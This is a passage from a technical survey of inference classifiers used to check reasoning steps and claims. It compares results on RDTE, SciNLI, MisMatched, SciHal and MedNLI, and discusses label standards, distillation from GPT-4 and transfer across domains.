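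Four of the paper's authors scored the decompositions, two to each item. They borrowed their criteria from informal logic, the branch of philosophy that studies everyday arguments. They scored each premise from 1 to 5 for relevance, redundancy and, in the science split, factuality. They then scored the whole decomposition from 1 to 5 for sufficiency, or how well the premises support the hypothesis. A checklist of more than 30 conditions tied the sufficiency score to the others. A decomposition passes if its sufficiency score is 4 or 5.

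One hypothesis was that erosion best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. The model generated three premises: widening is one change in the canyon's landscape, erosion can change a landscape, and the Grand Canyon is a landscape. All three are true, but they don't establish that erosion widened the canyon, and the third adds little. The decomposition scored 2.

Only 27% of the decompositions passed. Almost half had at least one irrelevant premise, and 36% had a redundant one. In the earlier *Faithful Question Answering with Monte-Carlo Planning* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), human judges using a simpler standard accepted only 38.3% of ChatGPT's steps on 50 EntailmentBank questions, although 92% of its answers were correct. These models date from 2022 and 2023, so the pass rates can't be used to judge current models. The steps are still a useful test because most of the invalid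 ones look plausible.

Weir and colleagues built RDTE for systems that search for proofs. In such a search, accepting a bad step wastes time on a useless branch or produces a faulty proof, while rejecting a good step often does little harm because other proofs are available. They therefore measured performance with F0.5, a version of F1 that gives precision more weight:

F0.5 = (1.25 × precision × recall) / (0.25 × precision + recall)

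For example, a checker with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4 gets an F0.5 of 0.67. With the two values swapped, it gets 0.44. F1 is 0.53 in both cases.

A checker that accepts everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of valid items. If 27% are valid, its F0.5 is 0.3375 / 1.0675, or about 32 out of 100. The 27% covers both splits, but the share in the science split can't be much higher. One version of ChatGPT accepted 97% of the valid science items with a precision of 31%, which is possible only if at most about 32% of the science items are valid. At 32%, accepting everything would score 37.

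The table gives results on the science split. The filter from NELLIE, an earlier proof-search system, is a small RoBERTa classifier that discards bad steps. Entailer-11B, from *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022), is a T5 model trained to write and check proofs. The short prompt for GPT-4 comes from *BaRDa* (2023), an older dataset of machine-written steps.

| Checker | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
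|---|---|---|---|
| NELLIE's filter | 33 | 76 | 37 |
| Off-the-shelf classifier | 42 | 68 | 45 |
| Entailer-11B | 45 | 68 | 48 |
| GPT-4, short prompt | 40 | 72 | 44 |
| GPT-4, RDTE rubric | 59 | 57 | 58 |
| GPT-4, RDTE rubric and examples | 55 | 90 | 59 |
| Accept everything (at 27% valid) | 27 | 100 | 32 |

More than half of the steps that the off-the-shelf classifier accepted were invalid, and NELLIE's filter was barely better than no filter. Unfamiliar subject matter cannot be the main reason, because both models had trained on school-science material. The off-the-shelf model, which the paper calls RoBERTa although it is a DeBERTa, was trained on about 600 datasets, including ARC, the source of the questions, and QASC, another set of school-science questions. Its results are therefore a poor test of what models learn from SNLI and MultiNLI. NELLIE's filter was trained on EntailmentBank,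 QASC and crowd workers' labels for machine-written science steps, but it came last among the trained checkers.

### What counts as a valid step

RDTE's pass mark differs from entailment. In the science split, an untrue premise normally limits the sufficiency score to 3, even if it entails the conclusion. A premise that restates the conclusion usually limits the score to 2. Both kinds of step can still count as entailment for an inference classifier, because a premise that contains the conclusion entails it, and the classifier's training pairs never required the premise to be true. Untrue premises appeared in 28% of the science items.

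The crowd labels that Tafjord and colleagues collected for Entailer follow a different standard. To obtain invalid steps, they had an early version of their model prove the wrong answers to EntailmentBank's training questions. In one proof, a rabbit has six legs because it is an animal and animals have six legs. Crowd workers then judged separately whether each premise was true and whether the conclusion followed from the premises. The rabbit step is valid if judged on the inference alone, as REVEAL's annotators judged logic steps, but it would fail in RDTE because one premise is false.

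This difference affects a large share of the labels. Hong and colleagues count 1,827 valid and 1,564 invalid steps in the Entailer data, so 54% were valid even though the steps were supposed to prove false answers. In RDTE's science split, no decomposition of a wrong answer passed. Weir and colleagues also found many redundant, irrelevant and fallacious arguments among the steps that earlier annotators had accepted, and they blame vague instructions. Before discussion, their own annotators agreed on 79% of items, compared with 70% for the Entailer labels. Tafjord and colleagues acknowledge that their loose definition of entailment added noise to the training data.

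GPT-4 scored 44 on RDTE's science split with the short prompt, about the same as the off-the-shelf classifier, and 58 with the RDTE rubric. Part of its low score therefore came from the short prompt's lack of the annotators' criteria. The classifiers never received the rubric in any form.

The same off-the-shelf classifier scored 79 on BaRDa, which looks like a collapse of 34 points on RDTE. But BaRDa has 1,787 valid steps and 1,213 invalid ones, so about 60% are valid and accepting everything already scores 65. The precision and recall that Weir and colleagues report make it possible to work out how the classifier behaved on each dataset:

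| Dataset | Share valid | Valid steps accepted | Invalid steps rejected | Balanced accuracy | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaRDa | 60% | 90% | 58% | 74% | 79 |
| RDTE, science | 27% (assumed) | 68% | 65% | 67% | 45 |

If the classifier had accepted the same proportions of valid and invalid steps on RDTE as on BaRDa, its F0.5 would still have been about 49. Most of the fall in F0.5 therefore comes from RDTE's smaller share of valid steps. The classifier also got worse at telling valid from invalid steps, but this decline was much smaller than the fall in raw scores. Balanced accuracy fell by about 7 points, or by about 12 if the share of valid science steps is at its upper limit of 32%. Some decline was likely because BaRDa keeps only the steps on which annotators agreed most.

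The best evidence on classifiers trained only on general inference data comes from Sanyal and colleagues. They tested a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and ANLI, none of which is about school science. On 100 items from the Entailer data, the model reached a macro-F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.91 for human annotators, 0.80 for GPT-4 and 0.43 for always choosing the most common label.

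This was one of the model's best results across ten datasets. On RACE, a set of reading questions from English exams, it scored 0.41, slightly below the 0.43 for always choosing the most common label. On SocialIQA, which tests common sense about social situations, it scored 0.45. Many Entailer items require only a simple substitution or combining two stated facts, whereas the social questions depend heavily on knowledge missing from the text. This contrast fits the results on EntailmentBank, where the classifiers also did well with explicit facts.

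The 0.87 can't be compared directly with the 45 on RDTE, however. It comes from a sample of only 100 items, and GPT-4's score on the same source rose from 0.80 to 0.86 when Sanyal and colleagues used the full set. Their items mix steps from EntailmentBank with crowd-labelled ones, so the score doesn't measure performance on machine-written steps alone. The majority-label score implies that about 75% of the items are valid, and at that share a checker could get an F0.5 of 79 by accepting everything. The two tests also used different classifiers and different kinds of material, such as a weak model's proof that rabbits have six legs and GPT-4's unsuccessful argument for a true statement about the Grand Canyon. Testing the RoBERTa model on RDTE using balanced accuracy would resolve much of this uncertainty.

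### Teaching a small classifier the stricter standard

Weir and colleagues needed a checker that was both strict and fast. A proof search calls its checker hundreds of times for every question, so GPT-4 was too slow and expensive. They used distillation instead, training a smaller model on labels from GPT-4. They ran their proof-search system on training questions and kept the decompositions it proposed. GPT-4 scored these with the RDTE rubric, which produced about 24,000 labelled decompositions in each domain. The researchers then converted the sufficiency scores to accept or reject and fine-tuned NELLIE's filter on 18,300 of the science labels.

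The table compares this student with its starting point and with GPT-4 on the science split. The F1 scores are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Checker | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NELLIE's filter before distillation | 33 | 76 | 37 | 46 |
| Student after distillation | 68 | 57 | 66 | 62 |
| GPT-4, RDTE rubric | 59 | 57 | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-4, RDTE rubric and examples | 55 | 90 | 59 | 68 |

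The reported F0.5 scores are consistent with the precision and recall columns. The formula gives 0.4845 / 0.74, or 65.5, for the student (reported as 66) and 0.619 / 1.038, or 59.6, for GPT-4 with examples (reported as 59). The small differences come from rounding in the precision and recall.

Fine-tuning raised the same network's score by 29 points. Weir and colleagues report a gain of 21 because they compare the student with the off-the-shelf classifier. On the HotpotQA split, the same procedure raised the filter's score from 36 to 56. For science, the new data added GPT-4's application of the rubric and many examples of the mistakes language models make when writing such steps, but no new subject matter, since the filter had already trained on school science.

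It is less clear whether the student surpassed its teacher. Weir and colleagues compare the student's precision of 68 and recall of 57 with the 55 and 90 of GPT-4 given worked examples, but the student's labels came from GPT-4 given only the rubric. The student had the same recall as that teacher and a precision 9 points higher. A student can outperform its teacher if training on thousands of labels averages out the teacher's random mistakes, but the sample is too small to be sure that this happened. If 27% of the science items are valid, the student accepted about 60 items, so the margin of error on its precision is about plus or minus 12 points.

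The ranking also depends on the measure. GPT-4 with examples scores 6 F1 points higher than the student, because it found 90% of the valid steps and the student found only 57%. The student suits a search that can succeed without every valid step, but it would be a poor choice for checking a single written argument, where false alarms on nearly half of the valid steps would make its warnings hard to use.

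The student's stricter standard also hurt its results on other labels. On BaRDa, it accepted only 47% of the valid steps, and its F0.5 of 72 matched that of the filter it started from. Many of those rejections count as mistakes under BaRDa's looser standard.

GPT-4's scores also needed adjustment, because a 4 from GPT-4 did not mean the same as a 4 from a human annotator, even though both used the same rubric. The annotators passed any decomposition with a sufficiency of 4 or 5, but Weir and colleagues got better results by accepting only decompositions that GPT-4 scored 5. With a cut-off of 4, GPT-4 given the rubric alone accepted every valid science item, but also so many invalid ones that precision fell from 59 to 39.

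### Whether better checking improves the answers

Weir and colleagues used their student models in TREEWISE, a system that answers a question by searching for an entailment tree for each option. For each hypothesis, it first looks for a document that entails it directly. If there is none, ChatGPT proposes about 40 decompositions, the checkers discard the bad ones, and the search continues with the premises of the rest. TREEWISE then chooses the option with the best tree.

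On 340 test questions from EntailmentBank, the student models raised TREEWISE's accuracy from 72.8% to 79.2%, or about 22 more correct answers. They also raised it from 69.0% to 73.2% when TREEWISE used Wikipedia instead of a clean list of science facts, and from 46.1% to 51.3% on HotpotQA. The classifier alone cannot be credited with these gains, because the improved version also included a ChatGPT model that Weir and colleagues had fine-tuned on GPT-4's judgements.

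The reported quality of the trees also improved, from 71.6 to 75.2 in the first of these settings. This evidence is weaker because it is partly circular. GPT-4 scored each step of a tree by the RDTE rubric, and the tree received the score of its worst step. Since the students had learned to imitate GPT-4's use of the same rubric, they selected steps that GPT-4 would later rate highly. GPT-4's scores on the science split had a rank correlation of 0.61 with human scores, so they are informative but no substitute for human judges. The gain in accuracy doesn't have this circularity, although a system can reach a correct answer through a faulty tree.

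Other systems also benefit from checking steps. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a DeBERTa classifier on the crowd labels from Entailer and on valid steps from EntailmentBank, and used it to guide a proof search. When they stopped scoring steps for validity, accuracy on 187 development questions fell from 67.7% to 61.0%.

Sanyal and colleagues checked whole answers. For each question, they sampled 40 chains of reasoning, scored how strongly each chain supported its own answer, and took a majority vote among the five highest-scoring chains. Their checker was a Flan-T5 model fine-tuned on general inference, reading and common-sense data that included no school science. On the harder ARC questions, this filter raised the accuracy of UL2, a fairly weak model, from 49.6% to 60.1%, but raised ChatGPT's only from 87.2% to 88.6%. A stronger model writes fewer chains that fail to support their own answers,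 so a checker has less to remove.

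## Research papers and claims written by AI research assistants

School-science proofs use short sentences and familiar facts, while research papers have longer sentences and specialist terms, and their authors leave much unsaid. SNLI and MultiNLI contain nothing of this kind, so researchers have built several datasets of scientific sentence pairs. These datasets can be used to measure how much performance a classifier loses when the subject changes but the labels and the form of the text stay the same. Their sentences were written by humans, so they can't be used to measure performance on machine-written text. SciHal, a 2025 competition, used claims from an AI research assistant.

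### How the pairs got their labels

SciTail, from 2018, covers only school-level science. Its builders turned science questions and their answers into statements, paired these with sentences from the web, and labelled each pair as entailment or not. It has 27,026 pairs, and its sentences average 10 to 11 words.

For SciNLI, Sadat and Caragea took 107,412 sentence pairs from computational linguistics papers, with sentences averaging about 27 words. A program found sentences that open with a linking phrase such as "Therefore", paired each one with the sentence before it, and took the label from the phrase, so nobody wrote a hypothesis or labelled the training pairs by hand. The program then deleted the phrase so that a classifier could not use it to predict the label.

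| Label | Relation between the sentences | Source of the training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | One specifies, generalises or restates the other | "Specifically", "That is", "In other words" |
| Reasoning | The first gives the reason, cause or condition for a result or conclusion in the second | "Therefore", "Thus", "As a result" |
| Contrasting | One contradicts, criticises, limits or is compared with the other | "However", "In contrast" |
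| Neutral | They are independent | Sentences paired at random within a paper |

Linking phrases are imperfect labels. For the development and test sets, three experts labelled each pair from the two sentences alone, and the researchers kept only the pairs where the majority agreed with the phrase. The majority agreed for 91.6% of contrasting pairs but only 74.6% of reasoning pairs. The researchers did not filter the training pairs this way, so experts might reject the labels of about a quarter of the reasoning pairs in the training set. The filter also makes the test pairs clearer than typical pairs from a paper.

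Sadat and Caragea (2024), in *MSCINLI*, applied the same method to five more fields: computer hardware, networks, software engineering, security and privacy, and machine learning (using papers from the NeurIPS conference). The resulting dataset, MSciNLI, has 132,320 pairs. All of these fields belong to computing, so Shaik, Sadat and colleagues (2025), in *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference*, added 2,700 human-labelled pairs from psychology, engineering and public health. Their benchmark, MisMatched, has no training set because it is meant to test classifiers on unfamiliar sciences.

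Taking sentences from real papers avoids the writing habits of crowd workers, but some shortcuts remain. Classifiers that saw only the second sentence had a macro-F1 between 53 and 58 on the three datasets, where random guessing would score 25. Shaik and colleagues conclude that MisMatched is free of such shortcuts because their classifiers lost more than 20 points without the first sentence. That loss shows that the first sentence matters, but the classifiers still scored about twice the chance level without it, so the second sentence alone carries substantial information about the label.

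### Why the "reasoning" label does not certify a step

One MisMatched pair comes from a public health paper on polluted water. The first sentence says that certain marker genes, and viruses such as norovirus, are associated mainly with human faeces or sewage. The second concludes that the genes can serve as a proxy for the risk from norovirus. The pair is correctly labelled as reasoning, because the first sentence gives a reason for the second.

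But the conclusion needs a further premise about how long the genes and the virus each survive in seawater. If the genes broke down faster than the virus, a sample with few marker genes could still be dangerous. The annotators were asked only to name the relation between the sentences, so they did not have to judge the strength of the argument or check whether the paper supplied that premise.

A checker has to learn from bad reasoning steps as well as good ones, but SciNLI's labels come from linking phrases, which can't separate the two. A weak inference introduced by "therefore" gets the same label as a sound one, and the other three labels cover restatements, contrasts and unrelated sentences rather than failed inferences. A classifier trained on SciNLI may therefore learn to recognise that one sentence is offered as a conclusion from another, which is true of almost any step a language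 model writes. RDTE is a better example to follow for a checker's training data because it has human scores for sufficiency, even though it is about a hundredth of SciNLI's size and its science is at school level.

### Moving from one science to another

The scientific datasets are more useful for measuring the effect of subject matter. Sadat and Caragea trained a separate copy of the classifier RoBERTa for each of six fields, using about 25,000 pairs per field, and tested every copy on all six. The fields were the five in MSciNLI plus computational linguistics. The table gives macro-F1 in percent, and the averages are calculated from the published scores.

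| Test field | Trained on the same field | Average of the other five | Lowest of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 74.9 | 73.9 | 72.7 |
| Networks | 73.3 | 71.8 | 70.9 |
| Software engineering | 74.4 | 73.4 | 71.8 |
| Security and privacy | 74.5 | 72.9 | 71.6 |
| Machine learning (NeurIPS) | 76.0 | 74.4 | 73.1 |
| Computational linguistics | 75.3 | 73.0 | 72.4 |

Training a model on a different field from the one it was tested on lowered its score by 1.5 points on average and never by more than 2.9. Many of these differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, and the model trained on networks did slightly better on hardware than the model trained on hardware. More data more than made up for the drop, as a single model trained on all five MSciNLI fields, with five times as many pairs, beat the specialised model in every field and scored 77.2 overall.

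The drop in scores was hardly larger when models moved outside computing. When Shaik and colleagues trained RoBERTa on SciNLI alone, it scored 78.2 on SciNLI and 75.4 on MisMatched. Adding MSciNLI to the training data shrank the gap to less than a point. The best result in their main comparison, a macro-F1 of 78.17, came from SciBERT trained on both datasets. SciBERT is a version of BERT pretrained on scientific papers instead of books and Wikipedia. It had scored 77.4 on the computing pairs, so its score did not fall outside computing.

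These comparisons may slightly overstate how well the classifiers perform. The test sets could differ in difficulty, and Shaik and colleagues used 300 labelled MisMatched pairs to decide when to stop training. Still, a larger model, Llama-2, gave a similar result. After fine-tuning on SciNLI, it scored 83.8 on that dataset and 82.9 on MisMatched.

A network's pretraining text can matter more than the field of the labelled pairs used to fine-tune it. Plain BERT, fine-tuned on the same data as SciBERT, scored only 71.4 on MisMatched, almost 7 points below SciBERT. RoBERTa matched SciBERT without specialised pretraining on scientific text, probably because its general pretraining was longer and used much more data. The performance of a checker for a new science may therefore depend more on a well-pretrained network than on labelled examples from that science.

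### From MultiNLI to scientific text

Scores dropped much more when the classifier was trained on everyday text. In another experiment, Sadat and Caragea reduced four datasets to two labels, entailment and not entailment, and trained RoBERTa on each dataset. The scores are again macro-F1 in percent.

| Training data | Tested on MultiNLI | SciTail | SciNLI | MSciNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 91.3 | 78.2 | 45.4 | 47.6 |
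| SciTail | 73.4 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 48.9 |
| SciNLI | 53.6 | 51.6 | 86.0 | 81.4 |
| MSciNLI | 58.7 | 55.7 | 83.2 | 82.6 |

On SciTail, the MultiNLI classifier scored 13 points lower than a classifier trained on SciTail itself. On SciNLI, it scored 45.4, about 41 points lower than a classifier trained on SciNLI and barely above the 42.9 it would have scored by always answering "not entailment".

The entailment label is looser in SciNLI and its successors than in MultiNLI, so the second gap shouldn't be read as a failure to understand research papers. In one MisMatched pair labelled entailment, the first sentence reports that binge eating disorder in one or both parents was associated with their children's emotional and behavioural development. The second says that a diagnosis in both parents had a direct effect on infants' emotional problems. An association doesn't establish a direct effect,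 so a MultiNLI annotator would probably call the pair neutral. A classifier that applied the MultiNLI standard correctly would then be marked wrong.

The change in what the labels mean probably explains most of the 41 points. SciNLI's sentences are also longer than SciTail's and share fewer words with each other, so we can't tell from the experiment exactly how much each cause contributed. But the losses between sciences were under 3 points when the labels stayed the same, so technical vocabulary alone is unlikely to be responsible.

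Prompted language models also had trouble with these labels. On MSciNLI, the best one, Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters, scored 51.8, compared with 77.2 for the fine-tuned RoBERTa. Human experts scored about 89 on a sample, and people without a background in the fields scored about 80. On MisMatched, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 62.95 and GPT-4o scored 62.73, both about 15 points below SciBERT.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how current ones perform. The scores also depended heavily on the instructions. Llama-2's macro-F1 on MSciNLI rose from 20 to 52 when the prompt offered the labels' definitions as answer choices and gave one worked example of each. On MisMatched, adding four examples to the prompt raised Gemini's score by 7 points and GPT-4o's by 12. SciBERT had learned the same conventions from more than 228,000 training pairs. Reasoning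 was the hardest label for both fine-tuned and prompted models. SciBERT's F1 on it was 75, while Phi-3, the best open model among those prompted, scored 44.

### SciHal: claims from a research assistant

None of these datasets contains text written by a language model. *Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content* (Li, Palfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used such text. The scientific publisher Elsevier took questions that researchers had asked its assistant, Scopus AI, about engineering, environmental science, medicine, computer science, and agriculture and biology. The assistant answered 488 of them, with up to 20 abstracts as references for each answer. The organisers then extracted individual claims from the answers. They gave competitors 3,592 labelled claims for training and used another 1,000 for validation and testing.

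Checking SciHal's claims resembles checking REVEAL's attribution steps, with the references as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. SciHal therefore does not test whether one step of an argument follows from the steps before it. The organisers had a language model alter 65% of the claims to obtain enough errors of each type, so not all the errors occurred naturally. Experts later labelled 38.7% of all claims as entailed, more than the 35% that were unaltered, so the references evidently still supported some of the altered claims.

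SciHal's main task had three labels: entailment, contradiction and unverifiable, which corresponds to neutral. Its contradiction label is broader than SNLI's because it includes claims that leave out an important condition. For example, if an abstract reports that exercise improves health when combined with a balanced diet, a claim that omits the diet counts as a contradiction under SciHal's definitions. It would be neutral in SNLI, because the abstract leaves the broader claim open. A second task split the errors into seven types.

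The organisers' selection method made the test claims unusually hard. One expert and a language model labelled each claim. If they agreed, the claim went into an easier training batch of 2,092. The remaining claims went to a second expert and then to a third, who decided the final label. These disputed claims made up the other 1,500 training claims and all of the validation and test claims. The first two experts chose the same one of three labels for only 55% of them, a chance-corrected agreement of 0.30.

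### Fine-tuned and prompted checkers on SciHal

The competition used weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for each label, weighted by the label's frequency. The table gives scores in percent on the 500 validation claims with three labels. The last row is calculated from the label frequencies in the whole dataset.

| System | Use of the training claims | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa and ModernBERT ensemble | Fine-tuning | 60 |
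| Simple classifier on Llama 3.1 70B's internal states | Training the classifier | 59 |
| DeBERTa alone | Fine-tuning | 58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Examples in the prompt | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuning | 50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | Examples in the prompt | 45 |
| GPT-4o | None | 43 |
| Small model on untuned DeBERTa's probabilities | Training the small model | 34 |
| Random guesses in proportion to the labels | None | 35 |

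In *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*, Schopf, Vladika and colleagues (2025) combined three inference classifiers, one DeBERTa and two versions of the newer ModernBERT, into an ensemble that won the three-label task. They fine-tuned all three on SciHal after training on large collections of general inference data. The ensemble chose the label with the most votes.

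On the final test set, the ensemble scored 62. The next three teams scored 60, 59 and 58, and the last of these used only prompted language models. With 500 claims, the margin of error on one score is about 4 points, so the ranking at the top is uncertain. Schopf and colleagues' claim that fine-tuned models clearly outperform prompting holds for the prompts they tried, but a more carefully built prompt came close to the winner.

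No entry in the table is strictly an untuned classifier. The closest is a pipeline in *From RAG to Reality* (Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov, 2025). It runs an off-the-shelf DeBERTa on claims and references, then passes the three resulting probabilities and a measure of the texts' similarity to a small model trained on SciHal's labels to choose the answer. The pipeline did no better than random guessing, while the same DeBERTa scored 58 when fine-tuned directly.

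This result suggests that adjusting the threshold would not have been enough, since the small model failed even though training could fit its threshold to the data. Machine authorship is an unlikely cause, because an off-the-shelf classifier did well on REVEAL's attribution steps. SciHal's disputed claims, its broader contradiction label and its long references are more likely causes.

Galimzianova and colleagues fine-tuned a SciBERT classifier that scored a surprisingly low 35. Long references may also have contributed, because SciBERT can process at most 512 tokens at once and a claim may cite several abstracts. But another team reached 56 on the test set with a differently trained SciBERT, so SciBERT's limits explain at most part of the low score.

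### What the training claims taught the classifiers

The type of training claims mattered more than the number. Schopf and colleagues' DeBERTa scored 57 after fine-tuning on the 1,500 disputed claims, but only 50 after fine-tuning on the 2,092 easier ones. Fine-tuning on both sets gave 56. All the claims came from the same five sciences, so the extra 7 points can't come from scientific vocabulary. The classifier probably learned from the disputed claims how the experts tended to decide borderline cases.

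Schopf and colleagues found that the experts had sometimes labelled nearly identical cases differently. When a claim contained information missing from the references, the experts sometimes called it unverifiable and sometimes a contradiction. Prompted models followed the written definitions and lost points when the experts departed from them. Asking DeepSeek-R1 to split each claim into parts and judge them separately lowered its score from 49 to 44. The model would reject a claim over one unsupported detail, while the experts seemed to accept claims that were broadly right.

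The choice of test claims may also have put prompted models at a disadvantage, because every test claim is one on which a language model disagreed with the first expert. A prompted model that made the same judgements as that language model would disagree with the expert on every claim, so it could be marked correct only where the final label differed from the expert's.

In *Detecting Hallucinations in Scientific Claims*, Cao, Yu and Subbalakshmi (2025) also tested their systems on the easier batch, where the selection favours language models. Their results provide a partial check on whether the selection explains the advantage of trained systems. On that batch, Llama 3.1 70B, prompted with examples, had a macro-F1 of 73.5, while a simple classifier trained on the same model's internal states scored 86.2. On the disputed batch, they scored 54.6 and 60.2 respectively. Training therefore helped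 on both kinds of claim, so its advantage was not just a product of the selection. With only a prompt, the newer Llama 3.3 70B scored 61.2 on the disputed batch, although it fell behind on the validation set.

Trained systems had their own advantage because the organisers divided the data by claim, not by question, so every test question also appeared in training. Li and colleagues found that fewer than 1.5% of test claims closely resembled a training claim, but they acknowledge that seeing the same questions and answers may reward memorisation. The language model that altered the claims could also have left patterns in their wording. Testing classifiers on the claims alone, as in the test that exposed the writing habits of SNLI's crowd workers, would show whether they exploited such patterns.

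### Errors that remained hard

No team predicted the finer labels well. On the final test set, four teams tied at a weighted F1 of 47, and a fifth scored 46. The next table gives F1 scores, in percent, for the experts and a prompted Llama 3.1 70B on disputed claims. The first expert's labels are scored against the second expert's, and Llama's are scored against the final labels.

| Label | Share of all claims | Expert against expert | Llama 3.1 70B |
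|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 38.7% | 62 | 66 |
| Related but unverifiable | 20.3% | 31 | 7 |
| Opposite meaning | 15.4% | 40 | 38 |
| Misinterpretation | 10.8% | 27 | 23 |
| Entity error | 5.6% | 26 | 50 |
| Unrelated and unverifiable | 4.1% | 14 | 31 |
| Numeric error | 2.9% | 50 | 49 |
| Missing information | 2.1% | 4 | 7 |

Wrong numbers were among the easier errors, probably because a checker can compare them directly with the source. Missing information was the hardest type for the experts, whose labels almost never matched. Llama's low score on this type may reflect a vague definition as much as a weakness of the model, since Cao and colleagues could not reliably distinguish missing information from "related but unverifiable" themselves.

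"Related but unverifiable" is the more serious problem, because it applies to a fifth of all claims. These claims stay on the topic of the references but add something the references don't cover. Llama correctly labelled only 3.5% of them and labelled many of the rest as entailed. The experts also struggled with this label, but their F1 was more than four times as high as Llama's.

Fine-tuning reduced this weakness but did not remove it. Galimzianova and colleagues examined their DeBERTa's errors on 360 claims held out from the training data, which were easier on average than the test claims. When used as a checker that accepts only claims it classifies as entailed, the model had a precision of 70% and a recall of 79%. It wrongly accepted 29 of the 89 unverifiable claims, compared with 17 of the 137 contradictions.

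The fine-tuned DeBERTa, the pipeline built on its untuned version and the prompted Qwen model all labelled one contradictory claim as entailed. The assistant had written that studies found several antibiotics in water sources, "suggesting that all water sources are likely contaminated" at harmful levels, but the references reported contamination only in engineered aquatic environments. The antibiotics named in the claim do appear in the references, and only the generalisation from some water to all water is unsupported.

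## Clinical notes and radiology reports

Hospital notes leave even more unsaid than research papers. Doctors drop verbs, abbreviate heavily and skip whatever a colleague would know. "No CP" means the patient has no chest pain, and a white-cell count of 12 is slightly high even if the doctor doesn't write that down. Patient records are also confidential, so researchers can't simply hand them to crowd workers. Clinical inference datasets therefore rely on small groups of experts or on automatic rules. Researchers can use these datasets to measure how well training on everyday sentence pairs carries over to medicine, and how well training on one kind of clinical text carries over to another.

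### How physicians wrote MedNLI

Romanov and Shivade (2018), in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, repeated the SNLI procedure with clinicians instead of crowd workers. The premises of their dataset, MedNLI, come from the medical-history sections of notes in MIMIC-III, a database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. For the premise "Patient has type II diabetes", the instructions give three example hypotheses: the patient has a chronic condition (definitely true), has hypertension (possibly true) and has normal insulin levels without medication (definitely false). Clinicians could use medical knowledge as well as common sense, so MedNLI labels can depend on medical knowledge, just as SNLI labels can depend on everyday knowledge.

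Four clinicians worked through 4,683 premises in six weeks and produced 14,049 pairs, split into 11,232 for training, 1,395 for development and 1,422 for testing. Premises average 20.0 tokens and hypotheses 5.8.

In a pilot, two radiologists labelled each other's pairs, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.78. They disagreed mostly about whether a sentence was definitely true or only possibly true. One clinician would consider what is generally true, while the other would think of exceptions, such as a patient who was lying. There wasn't enough time or money to get a second label for the full dataset, so most pairs have only their author's label.

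### From everyday pairs to patient notes

Romanov and Shivade tested three neural networks that predate large pretrained models. The simplest, a bag-of-words model, adds up the vectors for the words in each sentence and so ignores word order, which InferSent and ESIM take into account. After training on MedNLI, the bag-of-words model had a test accuracy of 70.2%, InferSent 73.5% and ESIM 73.1%.

The researchers then used SNLI and each of the five MultiNLI training genres in three ways. In direct transfer, a model trained only on the everyday pairs. In sequential transfer, it trained on them first and then on MedNLI. In multi-target transfer, the everyday and clinical pairs shared the network's lower layers but had separate upper layers. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with training on MedNLI alone.| Method and model | SNLI | Fiction | Government | Slate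 | Telephone | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, bag-of-words | −21.8 | −21.6 | −23.8 | −23.2 | −25.7 | −25.4 |
| Direct, InferSent | −24.2 | −25.6 | −27.2 | −25.7 | −27.3 | −29.1 |
| Direct, ESIM | −22.8 | −21.4 | −26.2 | −21.6 | −25.6 | −23.5 |
| Sequential, bag-of-words | +1.8 | +1.3 | +1.0 | +1.9 | +1.7 | +1.6 |
| Sequential, InferSent | −1.8 | +0.4 | +0.8 | +0.9 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
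| Sequential, ESIM | −2.5 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.2 | −1.1 | −0.7 |
| Multi-target, bag-of-words | +2.4 | +1.4 | +1.3 | +1.1 | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| Multi-target, InferSent | −2.5 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| Multi-target, ESIM | −0.7 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

Models trained without any clinical pairs were 44% to 52% accurate, compared with 33% for guessing. The choice of training source made little difference, and SNLI was no better than the MultiNLI genres although it is much larger. When the models also trained on MedNLI, the non-clinical pairs helped the bag-of-words model slightly, barely helped InferSent, and often hurt ESIM.

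A loss of 21 to 29 points is far larger than the losses of under 3 points between scientific fields. A change in the labels explains this loss less well than it explains the drop on SciNLI, because MedNLI kept SNLI's label definitions and short sentence pairs. A lack of medical knowledge is a more likely cause. Even models trained on MedNLI made many errors involving abbreviations, medical facts or numbers. For example, they didn't recognise that an oxygen level of 81–82% is poor.

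But some of the loss may have nothing to do with medicine, because only a model trained on MedNLI can also learn the writing habits of the people who wrote that dataset. Romanov and Shivade found that a simple classifier trained on MedNLI scored 61.9 when it saw only the hypotheses, at least 10 points more than any of the direct-transfer models, which saw both sentences.

Pretrained networks benefited more from the everyday sentence pairs. *Surf at MEDIQA 2019* (Nam, Yoon and Jung, 2019) compared BERT with BioBERT, a version of BERT further pretrained on biomedical papers. Each network was trained on MedNLI, either directly or after training on the everyday pairs. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

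| Training before MedNLI | BERT | BioBERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5 | 79.0 |
| MultiNLI | 78.6 | 80.8 |
| SNLI | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| MultiNLI, then SNLI | 78.1 | 80.3 |
| SNLI, then MultiNLI | 78.0 | 82.6 |

Every combination helped, but the margin of error on a single score is about 2 points, so only BioBERT's larger gains are convincing. Everyday pairs seem most useful to a network already trained on the vocabulary. Spelling out abbreviations raised the plain BioBERT's score by 0.9 points but lowered the best BioBERT's by 0.8.

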